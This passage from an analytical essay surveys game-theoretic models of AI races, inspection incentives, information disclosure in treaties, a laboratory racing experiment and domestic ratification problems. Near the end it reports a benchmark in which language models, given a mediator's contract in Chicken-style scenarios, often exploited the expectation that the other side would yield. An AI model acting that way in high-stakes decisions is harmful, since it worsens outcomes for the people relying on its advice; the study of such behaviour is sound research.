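Suppose there are 100 companies, all of which would violate without inspections, and one fewer violates for each company the agent inspects. If the agent inspects 20 companies at random, 80 violate and it catches 16. If it inspects 80, only 20 violate and it again catches 16. The authority can't tell these cases apart, so it can't reward the agent for inspecting more, and the agent inspects only 20. Raising the expected punishment can even weaken deterrence in this model, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can get from the agent. If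 the agent strongly wants to reduce violations, the authority has the opposite problem and can get only high levels of monitoring.

The number of fines is therefore a poor measure of an AI regulator's work. A government would learn more from reports on which models the regulator tested and how thoroughly.

In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova, The Anh Han and colleagues model developers, users and regulators as groups whose members tend to copy whichever strategy has had the highest payoff. Developers choose whether to make their AI trustworthy, users choose whether to trust it, and regulators choose whether to regulate effectively, which costs them more. In this model, trustworthy AI and users' trust emerge only if regulators have an incentive to regulate effectively.

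One remedy in the model is for governments to reward effective regulators, which leads to some trustworthy development if the AI is not too risky for its users. Another is for users to base their trust on how well the regulators perform, which works if regulation is not too expensive. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), by Balabanova and colleagues, again including Han, adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators. Their reports can partly replace formal regulation, but good investigations cost money too, so the commentators also need an incentive.

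These remedies suit commercial AI better than an arms race. A secret military project has no customers who could withdraw their trust, and the government that would reward its regulator also wants the project to succeed. An international inspectorate would avoid that conflict of interest only if its budget and its staff's careers did not depend on the states it inspects.

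## What states know and how people actually choose

Anyone who predicts an AI race from its equilibrium must assume that each state knows enough about its rival, works out its best response and acts on it as a single decision-maker. Research on information, laboratory behaviour and domestic politics gives reasons to doubt all three.

### Racing without knowing who is ahead

A state may know how capable its own AI programme is but not how capable its rival's is. Game theorists analyse such cases with Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where a strategy is a rule for what a state does at each level of capability it might have. The rules are in equilibrium if each state does as well as it can on average, given its beliefs about its rival's capability and the rule its rival follows.

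Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used this approach in *Racing to the Precipice* to ask whether a race becomes safer when the competitors know more. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

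A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely. The number η measures enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know (safety never exceeds 1):

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of µ/(2η).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + η), so weak teams cut the most corners.
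- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses Δ/η. This is the highest level at which the other team gains nothing by cutting enough corners to overtake.

Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth in 2013 to say that a team did not know its own capability, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Two pairs of teams show what public knowledge does when µ is 2 and η is 1.

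| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 30% | 0% |

Public knowledge makes the close race far more dangerous, because the leader can stay ahead only by abandoning most of its precautions. It makes the uneven race safe, because the leader can see it need not hurry. The average effect depends on how common close races are and how much the teams fear losing.

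| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, η = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, η = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. In their model, ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the second row shows. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

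The team with the highest score always wins in this model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. In its version, a state whose score is higher by *D* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mD*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

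In the main example, where µ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, making capabilities public increases the risk if *m* is above 6 and reduces it if *m* is lower. When luck matters more, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because they usually expect a wider gap, which a slightly larger role for luck would not close.

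This complicates Roussel and colleagues' conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more cases, for which they cite Armstrong and colleagues. In Roussel and colleagues' model, 1/σ has the same role as *m*, so decisiveness is 10 in the main example and 5 in the version with more luck. The conjecture might hold in one of these versions but not the other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with past races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but hid how few it had. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This case fits the model only loosely. The states in the model know the true range of possible capabilities, but the Air Force was badly wrong,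 partly because the Soviet Union had deliberately misled it.

### What a treaty should disclose

Several proposed AI agreements would have states open their research or data centres to each other. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, revealing capabilities is safer early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, than near the end.

Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. The race had become more decisive, and news that a rival was close behind would have been more dangerous than before.

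However, neither model includes an agreement. In both, states choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other's choices. The threat of retaliation depends on knowing whether a rival is complying, which the inspections discussed earlier reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information would have a different role if states could make their behaviour depend on each other's.

The warning about disclosure therefore applies most directly to a treaty that requires openness without limiting development, or to the period after a limit collapses. If the two closely matched teams in the example had disclosed everything under an agreement that then failed, the risk would be 90%, compared with 25% if they had kept their capabilities secret. This is a reason to design inspections that reveal how a state uses its chips but not how good its best model is, although an inspector who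 examines a training run may learn both.

Disclosure can also prevent a race by showing that one state is far behind. That state might then agree to hold back in return for other technology, as in *The IAEA Solution*, where the bargain depends on the size of the gap. But a state that gains by looking strong will exaggerate, as the Soviet Union did, so the others need a way to check what it discloses.

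### An experiment with an artificial race

States may not play the equilibrium even if they know everything relevant. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

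In every round, both players chose at the same time between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development, which correspond to restraint and racing. Restraint moved a player forward 1 step and racing 1.5 steps. Players also earned points each round.

| A player's own choice | Points if the other restrains | Points if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Each player could see the other's past choices, progress and risk.

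At the end of the game, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had raced, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had raced in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

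Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would race less at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often people raced. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, did race significantly more than the other two.

To compare these results with theory, suppose each player must either restrain in every round or race in every round. If *p* is the maximum risk, a player's expected total is as follows.

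| | The other always restrains | The other always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Always restrain** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always race** | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 0.515. Mutual racing is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, which means *p* ≤ 0.921. Mutual racing is therefore the only one of the two that is an equilibrium when *p* is below 0.515, and mutual restraint is the only one when *p* is above 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria and the game is a stag hunt.

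The table compares this with how often people raced after the first round. It also shows how confident a player must be in the other's restraint for restraint to be worthwhile. This threshold is not in the paper but follows from the same payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Equilibria | Confidence needed to restrain | Share of choices to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mutual racing only | – | 64% |
| 60% | Mutual restraint and mutual racing | 68% | 56% |
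| 90% | Mutual restraint and mutual racing | 3% | 56% |

At 10%, everyone should have raced, but people chose restraint more than a third of the time. At 90%, players should have chosen restraint unless they were almost certain the other would race, but they raced most of the time. The increase from 60% to 90% should have made restraint much more attractive, but it made no visible difference to what people chose.

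The prediction still fails when players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the other player's last move, one starting with restraint and the other with racing. Always restraining is then never an equilibrium, because an opponent who races once and copies afterwards finishes half a step ahead at almost no risk. At 10% and 60%, the equilibria still lead to constant racing. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with restraint and copy each other, which predicts no racing.

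They also built a model in which players tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more. It fitted the data best when payoffs only weakly influenced what players imitated, much as partly random choices best explained behaviour in the experiment on theft and penalties.

The strongest pattern in the main analysis was that people raced more after the other player had raced. In one version, this more than doubled the odds of racing. But in the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being generally more inclined to race than others, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

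The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had shown restraint, a player's odds of racing were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a round in which a player had raced, that player was estimated to be slightly more likely to race again when ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish causation.

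Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weak teams cut the most corners when each team knows only its own capability. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, a weak laggard holds back until it catches up.

A laboratory game can refute the claim that people who know the payoffs will reliably play the equilibrium, but it can't show how often a government would race. Participants had two minutes for each choice and a few pounds at stake, while governments have months and teams of analysts. The extra time and analysis might bring governments closer to the equilibrium, if the analysts agree on the payoffs.

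The experiment also left out much of what makes an AI race difficult. A reckless winner endangered only itself, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both states and everyone else. Players couldn't make promises, although promises had large effects in some of the stag hunt experiments. Since the amount of competition was the same in all three groups, the experiment did not test the paper's recommendation to reduce competitive pressure. Its most useful lesson for a treaty may be that one visible breach could lead to another, which would be a reason to explain accidental breaches quickly.

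### Language models in similar games

Language models don't reliably play the equilibrium either. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple games, with the same model choosing for both sides. The models missed the outcome with the highest total payoff 39% of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas, such as two rivals deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, both sides chose restraint in an average of 47% of cases. The rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, both of which newer models have since overtaken.

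When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. A government that asked a model for advice might therefore get a different answer depending on whether it described the situation or listed only the payoffs.

Adding a trusted mediator to the scenarios raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, the rate at which both sides refused to back down rose from 6% to 38% with a contract. The models had learned that the other side would give way, and often took advantage of it.

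### Agreements that fail at home

The analysis so far has assumed that each state has one set of payoffs and does whatever serves it best. Roussel and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model, since an American president's party also has to think about an election every four years. A policy that serves the country over decades may still lose the party the next election.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They face foreign governments at one table and legislators, officials, interest groups and their own advisers at the other. An agreement has to succeed at both. Putnam calls approval at home "ratification" even when nobody votes. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated abroad. AI companies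 could have the same effect by obstructing a limit on training. The problem also arises outside democracies. Japan's military, for instance, had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930.

Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would win approval at home. Suppose the US Senate would approve a pause in AI development of up to 24 months, and the Chinese leadership would accept nothing shorter than 6. Any length in between is possible. If opposition in the Senate lowers its limit to 12 months, American negotiators can truthfully say that they can't accept more, so the opposition strengthens their bargaining position. But if the limit falls to 3 months, no agreement is possible.

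Negotiators can also misjudge what they can deliver. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get its promise approved at home. In the 1960s the United States agreed in trade talks to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule, but Congress did not ratify the change.

The Nash test is a test for voluntary defection, so an agreement can pass it and still fail because of domestic politics. In RAND's stag hunt, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If it trusts the rival government completely but sees a 40% chance that the rival's legislature or next president will abandon the agreement, it is only 60% sure and should race.

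Fear of involuntary defection also makes voluntary defection more tempting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a discount factor of 0.55 keeps a state from cheating, because the threshold is 0.5. If there is also a 10% chance each year that domestic politics will end the agreement, later cooperation counts for less, and the effective discount factor falls to about 0.495. The state then does better by cheating while the agreement lasts.

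Retaliation is also harder to design. Punishing a government for a violation it could not prevent has little deterrent effect, but a policy of forgiving such violations would encourage governments to disguise deliberate cheating as domestic failure. Putnam notes that the two can be hard to tell apart.

Companies add another difficulty because they may not bear all the harm they risk. Suppose a company values first and second place as its government does, but bears only a third of the harm from racing. In the stag hunt, the government gets 6 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone. The company would get 6 from mutual restraint and 7 from racing alone, so it would want to race even though its government wants to comply. The government would have to enforce the agreement against its own industry.

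Domestic divisions can also make an agreement easier to reach. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the summit to overcome opponents at home. The governments carried out nearly everything they had promised, even though West Germany and Japan acted more than six months before the United States decided on oil. A model with one set of payoffs per country would miss the opportunity for a deal and the reason the United States did not cheat after the others had acted.

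In later research, leaders have more freedom than Putnam's account might suggest. *The Ratification Premium* is part of a line of work emphasising that even democratic leaders can get around constraints, for example by making deals with other elites. Before negotiating an AI agreement abroad, a president might win over the leading companies or a few influential senators. An agreement that depended on such deals could be vulnerable when the people who made them left office.

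### Why use such simple models?

Modellers reply that they are not trying to forecast what states will do. Roussel and colleagues write that their framework indicates which outcomes are stable and does not predict which strategy a rival will choose. They warn that a model with elections, many actors and uncertain beliefs could be harder to understand and apply to fewer situations. Armstrong and colleagues list ways to refine their model but judge the simple version "enough to gain useful insights". On this view, a model is meant to identify what could be changed to alter the outcome.

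This is a good defence when a lever, such as reducing enmity, works in the same direction across different models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and µ equal to 1, halving enmity (η) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero if neither team knows either's capability, from 67% to 56% if each knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% if both capabilities are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that lower enmity never makes states less careful. In RAND's model, making second place more valuable reduces the temptation to race alone.

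The defence is weaker for disclosure, because whether disclosure helps or hurts depends on how decisive the race is, and nobody has measured that for AI. Raising the private risk of racing has a clear effect in theory, but in the experiment people raced as often when the risk was 90% as when it was 60%. On present evidence, governments have better reason to make losing the race less harmful than to publish how close they are to winning.
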